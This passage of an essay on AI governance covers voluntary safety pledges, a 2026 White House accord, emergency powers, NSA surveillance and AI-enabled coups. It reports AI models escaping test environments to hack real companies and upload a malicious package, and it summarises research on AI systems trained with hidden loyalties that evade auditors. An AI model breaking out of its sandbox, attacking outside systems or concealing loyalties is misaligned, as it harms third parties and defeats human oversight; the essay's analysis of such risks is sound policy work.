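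The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement, and several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies whose models anyone can download and inspect (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). But readers can check the finding about pauses without trusting the panel, by comparing the companies' old and new policies.

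### Break-ins and pauses in 2026

Soon afterwards the companies disclosed some of their most serious failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

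Other companies had similar accidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins by their own models. OpenAI disclosed one as well. The companies deserve some credit for these disclosures, since they were embarrassing and gave regulators a reason to investigate. But the companies had failed to take the basic precaution of making sure that a model practising attacks could not reach anybody's real computers.

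OpenAI also stopped work to its own disadvantage. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*, it now trains such models without a live internet connection. During the pause it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

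On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and other developers have not stopped. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to make its own model safer or harder to steal.

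These decisions are evidence that companies will sometimes give up time and money for safety without a government order, but weaker evidence that anyone can rely on them to do so. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to halt unilaterally, but in November it delayed a model unilaterally. It behaved better than its policy required, but others cannot easily plan around restraint that nobody has promised. Outsiders also hear about the pauses that companies announce, but not about those that staff wanted and managers refused.

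### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page voluntary accord. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) set out its main terms. Each company would adopt "robust internal controls" and work with an independent external auditor to assess whether they were effective. A committee of its board would review the internal and external auditors' findings. The signatories added that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law.

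On 3 December the White House gave the companies until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. It also set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for the companies' internal controls. The auditors will therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should check, and the value of their audits will depend largely on how demanding those standards are.

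The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it (The News International, 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*). Trump called it "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rees explained INPO in much the same way, but INPO's members inspected one another's plants, whereas the accord's published terms give developers no right to inspect one another.

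Policy researchers disagreed about the voluntary AI accord from the White House and leading companies. Wheeler (2026), at the Brookings Institution, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thought it left other questions unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the accord would need to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

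The history of Responsible Care supports Wheeler. A company that writes its own controls can choose ones it already meets, and NPR noted that the companies were already taking or had promised some of the steps in the accord. But the accord requires outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in its first decade. An auditor who found serious failures would at least have to report them to a committee of directors. Such reports could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, although they would not have stopped the staff from leaving.

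### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Antitrust law makes it difficult for companies to go much further together. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, because such agreements usually leave customers paying more for less. King and Lenox gave antitrust law as one reason the chemical association could not easily punish its members. When the Deepwater Horizon commission proposed a version of INPO for offshore drilling, it warned that oil executives would need assurances that working together on safety would not lead to antitrust claims.

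On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

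The subscribers may well lose, because making similar public statements is not the same as making an agreement. But the threat of such suits could still discourage companies from the restraint most likely to matter. Anthropic can safely delay a model on its own, but that may postpone the danger by only a few days. A delay by all the leading developers would do much more, but it is also more likely to violate antitrust law.

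Antitrust law has a good purpose, since a few dominant companies could use safety as an excuse to divide the market or keep out newcomers. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies share warnings and test results. A joint pause would be safer if a government imposed the same limit on everyone, because the companies would not have to negotiate with one another and officials could refuse terms that mainly protected profits.

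### When self-regulation has worked

King later identified three features of effective programmes, according to the Tuck School of Business. Governments or campaigners can threaten members that misbehave, impartial people check compliance, and members have somewhere to discuss and revise the rules. INPO had all three, while Responsible Care at first had little beyond the third. The biologists who met at Asilomar also wrote their own rules, but the NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that broke them.

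The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government but cannot replace it, and cited two failures. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest American investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns badly misjudged a fall in house prices. Electricity companies that had opposed rules on toxic coal ash offered a voluntary plan, and federal regulators held off imposing rules. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

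AI developers share some of the conditions that made INPO work. There are few of them, and the government can act against one overnight, as it showed in June when it shut off Anthropic's models. But one developer's failure hurts the others less than a nuclear operator's would, and may even help them. Anthropic's customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. A developer that tells competitors about its mistakes therefore risks losing customers to them. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI did test each other's released models and publish the results, but neither could make the other fix anything.

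The accord lacks a dependable link between a bad inspection and a penalty. At Peach Bottom, INPO's criticism mattered because the regulator would not let the plant restart until the problems were fixed. Under the accord, an auditor's criticism goes to a committee of the company's own board. If the standards due in January also required auditors to report serious failures to a public regulator that could delay a release, companies would have much more reason to listen to the auditors.

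## Can power be taken back once it is granted?

A regulator strong enough to stop AI companies could also misuse its power, and the people who welcomed it might be unable to remove it. Governments often take extra powers in a crisis and promise to give them up afterwards, so there is a good deal of evidence about whether they do.

### Emergency powers

About nine in ten national constitutions set out who may declare a state of emergency and what the government may then do. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019, and that 99 were under one at the same time in May 2020. It scores each constitution from 0 to 1 on six questions. Three cover how easily a government can declare an emergency: who may declare it, who else must agree, and which events justify it. The other three cover the powers the government gains,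 such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press.

Many countries give up emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, studied 850 emergencies and found that a fair share of countries very quickly returned to their earlier standards of civil liberties and government. Countries took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency, and some may never have fully recovered. A very strong protector may therefore be harder to keep temporary.

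Governments also break the rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classifies 115 of 853 states of emergency, or about 13 per cent, as unlawful because the government declared them improperly, exceeded its powers or kept those powers past the legal limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) finds that this pattern reversed during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that unlawful behaviour was more common where the rule of law was stronger. Perhaps violations are easier to find where courts and newspapers are free to look for them.

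Emergencies may also do lasting damage to democracy. *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) covers 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and finds that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If 4 in 100 democracies would normally erode in a given year, for example, 7 in 100 would erode under a state of emergency, which is a large increase but still leaves most of them intact.

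This evidence doesn't prove that emergency powers cause the harm. A coup attempt or an economic collapse can damage a democracy by itself, and a leader who already plans to weaken the courts has more reason to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, found that countries under a state of emergency suffered more repression and further terrorist attacks, but governments that expect more attacks are also more likely to declare a state of emergency.

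Natural disasters offer a better test because governments do not cause them. The disaster study that Cremer and Kemp cite, also by Bjørnskov and Voigt, covers up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. It linked the extra deaths to the emergency powers that constitutions offered the executive, especially the power to suspend rights, but found no significant difference in deaths between disasters in which the government declared an emergency and those in which it did not. If the powers themselves caused the extra deaths, one would expect the effect to be largest when governments could use them. Generous emergency powers may partly be a sign of another weakness in how a country is run.

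Counting emergency declarations can also miss what happens to the powers they grant. France declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it five times. The Transnational Institute's *When a Temporary State of Emergency becomes Permanent* recounts that France wrote many of the emergency powers into ordinary law when the emergency ended in November 2017. In Turkey, President Erdoğan used the emergency that followed a failed coup in 2016 to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees and to change the constitution in favour of his own office.

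Written limits on power have an effect in some cases but not in others. Constitutional rules influence when governments declare emergencies, and *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found signs that these rules constrain even governments that came to power in a military coup. But *Is Constitutionalized Media Freedom only Window Dressing?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found that constitutional protection for the press did not soften the restrictions that followed terrorist attacks.

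### America's telephone records, 2001–2015

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records gave the numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. This history comes from *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), written when he chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. At first the president alone authorized the collection, renewing his order every 30 to 45 days. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, began approving it under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which lets the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation.

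The programme's rules allowed analysts to search only for a number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. They could then look at everyone in contact with that number, everyone in contact with those people, and one step further. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one suspected number would lead to about a million others.

Each of the court's approvals lasted about 90 days, so it must have approved the programme nearly 30 times before June 2013, when the *Guardian* revealed it using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. No judge on the court wrote an opinion explaining why section 215 allowed the programme until August 2013. The oversight board had been no help either. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007, but it had no confirmed members until August 2012, and Medine took office a week before the *Guardian*'s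 story.

The board reported in January 2014 that section 215 gave the programme no adequate legal basis. The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and treating every call in the country as "relevant" made the word meaningless. Section 215 also did not authorize the NSA to collect anything. The board found no evidence of bad faith, and blamed breaches of the court's rules on the programme's size and technical complexity. Officials can therefore exceed their legal authority for years while believing they are doing their duty.

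The board also judged that the programme had minimal value. It could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Free Government Information quotes the board's finding that the programme had never directly contributed to the discovery of a previously unknown plot. Two of the five members disagreed with the recommendation to end the programme.

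A surveillance programme aimed at rare plots could be worth having before it has caught one. If it stopped one plot every 20 years on average, it would have a 70 per cent chance of stopping none in any given seven years. But supporters of almost any kind of surveillance could use the same argument to dismiss evidence that it does not work.

A year after the report, the government was still collecting the records (Common Dreams, 2015). In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorize the programme. Section 215 was also about to expire unless Congress renewed it. On 2 June, President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which gave the government 180 days to wind the programme down. The programme's authority ended on 28 November (The Intercept, *Snowden Effect in Action*, 2015). By then, the intelligence agencies had less reason to resist. According to ODNI's *Implementation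 of the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015* (2015), a fact sheet from the office that oversees the agencies, officials had recommended a replacement that would preserve "key capabilities".

The programme ran in secret for more than eleven years and then in public for nearly two and a half. Its authority always had an expiry date, but the 90-day deadlines made little difference because government lawyers sought each renewal from the same secret court, which heard only the government's side. But the 2015 deadline forced members of Congress to vote in public on a programme their constituents had heard of.

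### When people refuse

The telephone programme became public because it needed staff and one of them disclosed it. Such disclosure is a poor safeguard if it depends on somebody risking prison, but a ruler cannot easily remove it as long as he needs many people.

Refusal can also work much faster. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demanded it. Of the 300 members, 190 got into the building and voted unanimously to end it, while some commanders held back from carrying out orders to drag them out. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. The members had the legal power to stop him, but they could use it only because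 soldiers hesitated, crowds obstructed the soldiers and the country was watching on television.

South Korea's legislators also had resources that President Yoon did not control, including their own seats, staff and supporters. A legislature would be much weaker if it depended on the president for information or security. Such dependence could become common if officials come to need AI for most of their work and the executive controls access to the best systems.

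### Coups without conspirators

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a ruler do without other people's cooperation. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Such systems do not exist yet. The paper describes three ways they could help a small group, or even one person, seize control of an established democracy.

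One danger is open loyalty to a leader. Suppose an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The president insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and their makers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. Some of the robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

Loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might train a system that seems to serve its users but really works for him. If AI did most of the company's research, he could tell this system to give its successor the same hidden loyalty, and the successor could do the same for the next one. Eventually an army might buy a later system with this loyalty, even though no other person had ever joined the plot.

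Finally, a few people might keep the most capable models to themselves. They could use these models to invent weapons or to hack into military robots built by others. They might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other troops did not intervene.

AI could weaken the check that Yoon ran into without replacing everybody. Suppose each person in a plot has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. Cutting the number of people the plot needs from 500 to 20 would raise its chance of staying secret from less than 1 per cent to 82 per cent.

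Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration* that governments now have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, because they then work harder, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. That reason would be much weaker if AI companies paid most of the taxes. A ruler who had replaced his soldiers, officials and taxpayers could then replace his fellow conspirators too. The result could be *lock-in*, a political or technical arrangement that is practically impossible to reverse.

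### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone stage a coup or plant hidden loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person would direct enough of it to seize power. Developers would split the work of building a model among teams so that nobody controlled every stage. They would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, which would reveal any later tampering.

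Outside auditors would search for hidden loyalties, and their success would depend heavily on how much access they had. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams that could study the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. An auditor who could only question a system might therefore certify it in good faith even though it had hidden loyalties.

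The paper also recommends sharing advanced AI widely, so that rivals can keep one another in check. This conflicts with the usual practice of restraining a dangerous technology by keeping it away from most people. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 essay, applies the worry about exclusive access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Limiting such a model to approved users, as the American government did in June 2026, may protect everyone else's computers, but it also leaves a powerful tool in fewer hands. As a compromise, Davidson and colleagues suggest restricting the most dangerous abilities to auditors, legislators from every major party and several parts of the government.

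In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent but called the number "very made up". He reached it by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40 per cent chance each, which would give 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the estimate should be higher because either a company or a president might try. The estimate is best read as a sign that he takes the danger seriously.

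Davidson also described obstacles that a plotter would face. Armies will probably use hundreds of specialized systems rather than one model, so an AI with a hidden loyalty would have to pass it on to all the equipment it helped design, while contractors and security staff looked for flaws. The plotter would also have to trust that his AI was loyal to him and not pursuing its own aims. These obstacles are less reassuring in countries such as China and Russia, where Davidson thinks the leader has already done half of what a takeover requires.

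A leader with enough power could abolish many of the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues admit this, but reply that he could not remove all of them alone, and that some people only think of seizing power when they see an easy opportunity. That seems right about people who drift into tyranny, but less so about those who plan it. Fear of a coup could even encourage one. A reader of Davidson and colleagues' LessWrong post, *AI-enabled coups*, warned that leaders might respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, so that anyone who seized power would be on their side.

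### Surveillance with proofs

If people decide they need strong surveillance, they might be able to design it to be hard to abuse. Nielsen calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He prefers this aim to provably safe AI because a proof of safety helps only if the people building the AI want it to be safe.

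He means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where they apply and practical safeguards elsewhere, not a mathematical proof that such a system would be beneficial. He is encouraged by how little designers have tried so far. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and seldom divide the work among people with different motives.

For example, suppose the law required companies that sell custom DNA to check every order against a list of dangerous sequences. A company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had checked every order without revealing what its customers were making. Another proof could show that the screening software reported only matches. The system could also encrypt each report so that reading it required three of five keyholders to agree. The five could include a court, a legislature and a foreign government.

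No proof could guarantee that officials would put only dangerous sequences on the list. No proof could rule out a second, secret machine copying the orders, or a conspiracy among three keyholders. A later government could also change the law and install different software.

A program that does exactly what its designers proved it would do can still misjudge many people. If a system watched all 8.2 billion people for signs of plotting mass murder and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about 8.2 million innocent people. If there were 8,200 real plotters, as Bostrom's guess implies, that would be about a thousand false alarms for each plotter.

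The telephone records programme shows the same limits. Better software might have prevented the technical breaches of the court's rules, but it could not have settled whether the law allowed the NSA to collect the records or whether they were useful.

Designers can also limit how long a power lasts. South Africa's constitution lets a simple majority of the National Assembly extend an emergency once, for up to three months, but requires 60 per cent for every later extension. Such rules seem to be unusual. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* argues that constitutions cover how emergencies begin far more thoroughly than how they end.

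Expiry dates on powers work better for temporary emergencies such as floods than for dangerous inventions, because people do not forget how to make a weapon. If controls on an easily made pathogen lapsed after a year, the pathogen would be as deadly as before. In such cases it may be wiser to make the controls permanent, regularly replace the people in charge of them, and choose powers that are hard to use for other purposes. Counting AI chips, for example, reveals little about anyone's politics and would be much less useful to a dictator than making everyone wear a camera.

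### New laws for AI developers

Some legislatures have begun to give outsiders legal ways to check *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the rules in New York and California. The law firm Morrison Foerster covers Illinois in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and The Next Web explains Europe's new powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

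| Law | Starts | Main checks | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Companies write their own frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | First fine of at most $1 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits | No audits until 2028 |
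| EU AI Act, enforcement powers | August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose large fines | May not cover research |

The American laws mostly help people find out what companies are doing. Employees and journalists can compare a company's behaviour with its published framework, and California's whistleblower protections let an employee report a danger without taking the risks Snowden took. But the reporting deadline matters only if a company notices an incident and admits it. Illinois's audits should be harder to evade, provided the auditors get the kind of access that let researchers find the hidden objective.

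Under these laws, only the European Commission can keep a model off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the fine could be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. New York's maximum fine for a first violation equals about ten minutes of the same company's revenue.

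The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month, over AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, published by The Next Web, says some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including such tests. If they are right, the Commission could block the sale of a finished model in Europe but might have no power over a more dangerous one that a company used only in its own laboratory. Davidson and colleagues expect hidden loyalties to begin there.

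All four laws are aimed at companies. The EU's act expressly exempts AI that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not stop a president from buying robot soldiers that follow his orders even when those orders are illegal.

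## Weighing prevented catastrophe against abused power

Anyone who gives an actor strong powers over a dangerous technology accepts some risk of abuse in return for a lower risk of catastrophe. Bostrom offered a reason to make that trade, but the history of emergency powers gives reasons to be wary of it. A short formula can show when the trade would be worthwhile, although most of its inputs are little better than guesses.

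### A simple test

Suppose people must choose between relying on a powerful actor and the best alternative. Six quantities matter, all covering the same period, such as a century:

- R is the chance of catastrophe if nobody restrains the technology.
- e is the share of that risk that relying on the actor would remove.
- e′ is the share that the best alternative would remove.
- a is the chance that the actor seriously abuses its power.
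- k is the chance that checks correct the abuse before it does lasting harm.
- h is the harm of uncorrected abuse relative to the catastrophe, so 0.5 means half as bad.

With reliance, the expected loss is (1 − e)R from catastrophe plus a(1 − k)h from abuse. With the alternative it is (1 − e′)R, assuming that the alternative brings no abuse of its own. Reliance is therefore better when

(e − e′)R > a(1 − k)h

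The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose R is 10 per cent, the actor would halve it, and nothing else would reduce it. Reliance then removes 5 percentage points of risk. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance of serious abuse and a 50 per cent chance of correcting it, and that uncorrected abuse would do half as much harm as the catastrophe. The expected loss from abuse is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, equivalent to the 5 percentage points of catastrophe risk that reliance removes.

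| Case | Risk removed, beyond the alternative | Expected loss from abuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5 points | 5 points | Tie |
| Better checks (k = 0.8) | 5 points | 2 points | Reliance wins |
| Better checks, but an alternative removes 0.3 of the risk | 2 points | 2 points | Tie |
| Better checks, but the protector also builds the danger (e = −0.2) | −2 points | 2 points | Reliance loses |

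In this case, better checks help as much as a stronger protector. Raising either k or e from 0.5 to 0.8 improves the result by 3 points.

In the last row, a government removes 30 per cent of the original danger by stopping other people's projects but adds 50 per cent through its own, so the risk of catastrophe rises from 10 to 12 per cent. Even perfect checks on abuse could not justify that arrangement, because the right-hand side of the formula cannot fall below zero. The Soviet Union was in roughly this position when it signed the ban on germ weapons and then built more of them.

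Even a strong protector may have a low e if, as Tabarrok warned, it does not want to prevent the catastrophe. A commenter on his essay, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, adds that very good vaccines or protective equipment might do the same job as mass surveillance, which would raise e′.

People who fear concentrated power also have to supply numbers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one needs to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Those explanations would support a high *a* and a low *k* in the formula.

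### What the formula leaves out

Restraint can do harm even when nobody abuses it. Bostrom's guess about plotters implies that a policy working as designed would jail 820,000 innocent people. One could add such harms to the right-hand side. With better checks and no alternative, reliance wins by 3 points, so harms from ordinary use worth more than 3 points would reverse the result.

Adding everything up also hides who bears each risk. Protection from a pandemic may benefit everyone, while abuse falls mainly on dissenters, minorities or foreigners. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a milder version of this problem in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they ask how a government could persuade the people and companies who benefit from open AI models to give them up because of a speculative risk to everyone.

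Some people think certain rights should never be traded away. A court should not knowingly convict an innocent person, for example, even if the conviction would deter several murders. Someone with this view could still use the formula to choose among policies that respect those rights. Bostrom presumes that even people highly suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He is probably right, but surveillance is "truly necessary" only if no alternative would work.

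Finally, the quantities affect one another, because checks can slow restraint as well as abuse. If raising k to 0.8 reduced e from 0.5 to 0.3, reliance would still be better by 1 point. If it reduced e to 0.15, reliance would be worse, and people would have been better off with the weaker checks.

### Caplan on lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan estimated the probability of the worst kind of abuse in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more.

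Caplan began with how such regimes had ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, very secure in power even while millions of their subjects starved. Change came from their successors. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatized Chinese farming, and Gorbachev lost control of his reforms. Caplan thought these leaders could have kept the old system going but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for it.

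He thought the main reason was that they could see other countries. Senior officials were especially likely to travel, and they found that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime could shut itself off, as Albania did, but it would then miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind its rivals. Officials in a totalitarian world government would have no other country to compare it with, and the government could stagnate without any rival overtaking it.

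Technology might also solve these regimes' problem of succession. Caplan thought the main threat to them came from secret doubters inside the ruling party, whom brain scans or genetic tests might identify. Longer lives for dictators would also make successions rare. He did not expect better cameras to make much difference, since fear had already kept ordinary people quiet.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
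|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

If the last two rows were the only possible futures, an overall figure of 5 per cent would imply about a one in five chance of a single world government. Caplan expected any such government to begin democratically. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that if that government turned totalitarian, no free countries would remain as a safety valve.

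He also argued that fear of catastrophe could lead to tyranny, because totalitarian movements grow when many people believe that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger. He accepted that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. But he warned people who want countries to unite against such threats that unification itself may turn out to be "the greater threat". In terms of the formula, a government that persuades people that R is high may also raise a.

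Caplan did not want anyone to rely too heavily on his figure. He wrote on his blog, Econlib (2008), that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario, and that readers who feared for their own futures because of the chapter were taking him too seriously.

### Estimates of extinction

Estimates of extinction risk involve more people but are not much firmer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for specialists in various dangers and for "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Its post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that four months of discussion, with rewards for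 good arguments, hardly changed either group's estimates.

Other surveys asked about AI alone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The audience at the Harvard event it studied gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent beforehand, probably in part because worried people were more likely to attend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports estimates from well-known individuals ranging from below 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

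The newest figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey held in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. With rapid progress, experts also saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. This probability is not the same as *a*, since many of those governments could fall for reasons unrelated to restraining technology, and voters or rebels might later restore democracy.

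Which of these estimates we use can decide whether such reliance is justified. Caplan's figures suggest that a single world government would raise the chance of a thousand-year tyranny by about 25 percentage points compared with keeping today's number of countries. If such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction, a world government would have to reduce extinction risk by at least 25 points over the same thousand years to be justified. If the superforecasters' 1 per cent held in every century, the total risk would be about 10 per cent, so even eliminating it would not justify a world government. At the specialists' 6 per cent, the total would be about 46 per cent, and removing slightly more than half of it would be enough.

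So far, nobody has found a good way to tell which group to believe. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but their overall accuracy was about the same. People who did well on these questions were no more likely to hold any particular view of the long-run risks.

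The wording of survey questions can matter even more. The blogger titotal reports in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the institute also questioned college graduates. They gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, when asked to complete "1 in X" after seeing examples such as death by lightning.

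Narayanan and Kapoor explain why better forecasters may not help. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has comparable records or a reliable theory for extinction caused by AI. A good record on ordinary questions does not show that someone is good at judging rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that a forecaster who always gives the true probability is better than one who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent.

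Their criticism applies equally to Caplan, since there has never been a world government to study. It also weakens one of their own conclusions, that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. One reader replied that someone who thinks the risk is impossible to estimate can hardly be confident in that conclusion.

Using any of these forecasts as R, the risk without restraint, raises a further problem. Some participants in the 2026 survey gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to make governments act in time. Putting their estimates into the formula would count that restraint twice and make additional protection look less valuable than it is.

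### Which outcome is harder to undo?

Extinction is permanent, while every tyranny so far has ended or may still end. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours therefore thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower than 5 per cent. This view is reasonable, but it does not contradict Caplan, who asked only about a regime that lasted a thousand years.

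The same page quotes a distinction from the philosopher Toby Ord. If a tyranny ends and leaves humanity with as good a future as before, he calls it a dark age. If it destroys almost all of humanity's potential, he counts it as an existential catastrophe, even if the tyranny later ends. For instance, a regime might suppress science until an asteroid that people could otherwise have deflected kills everyone.

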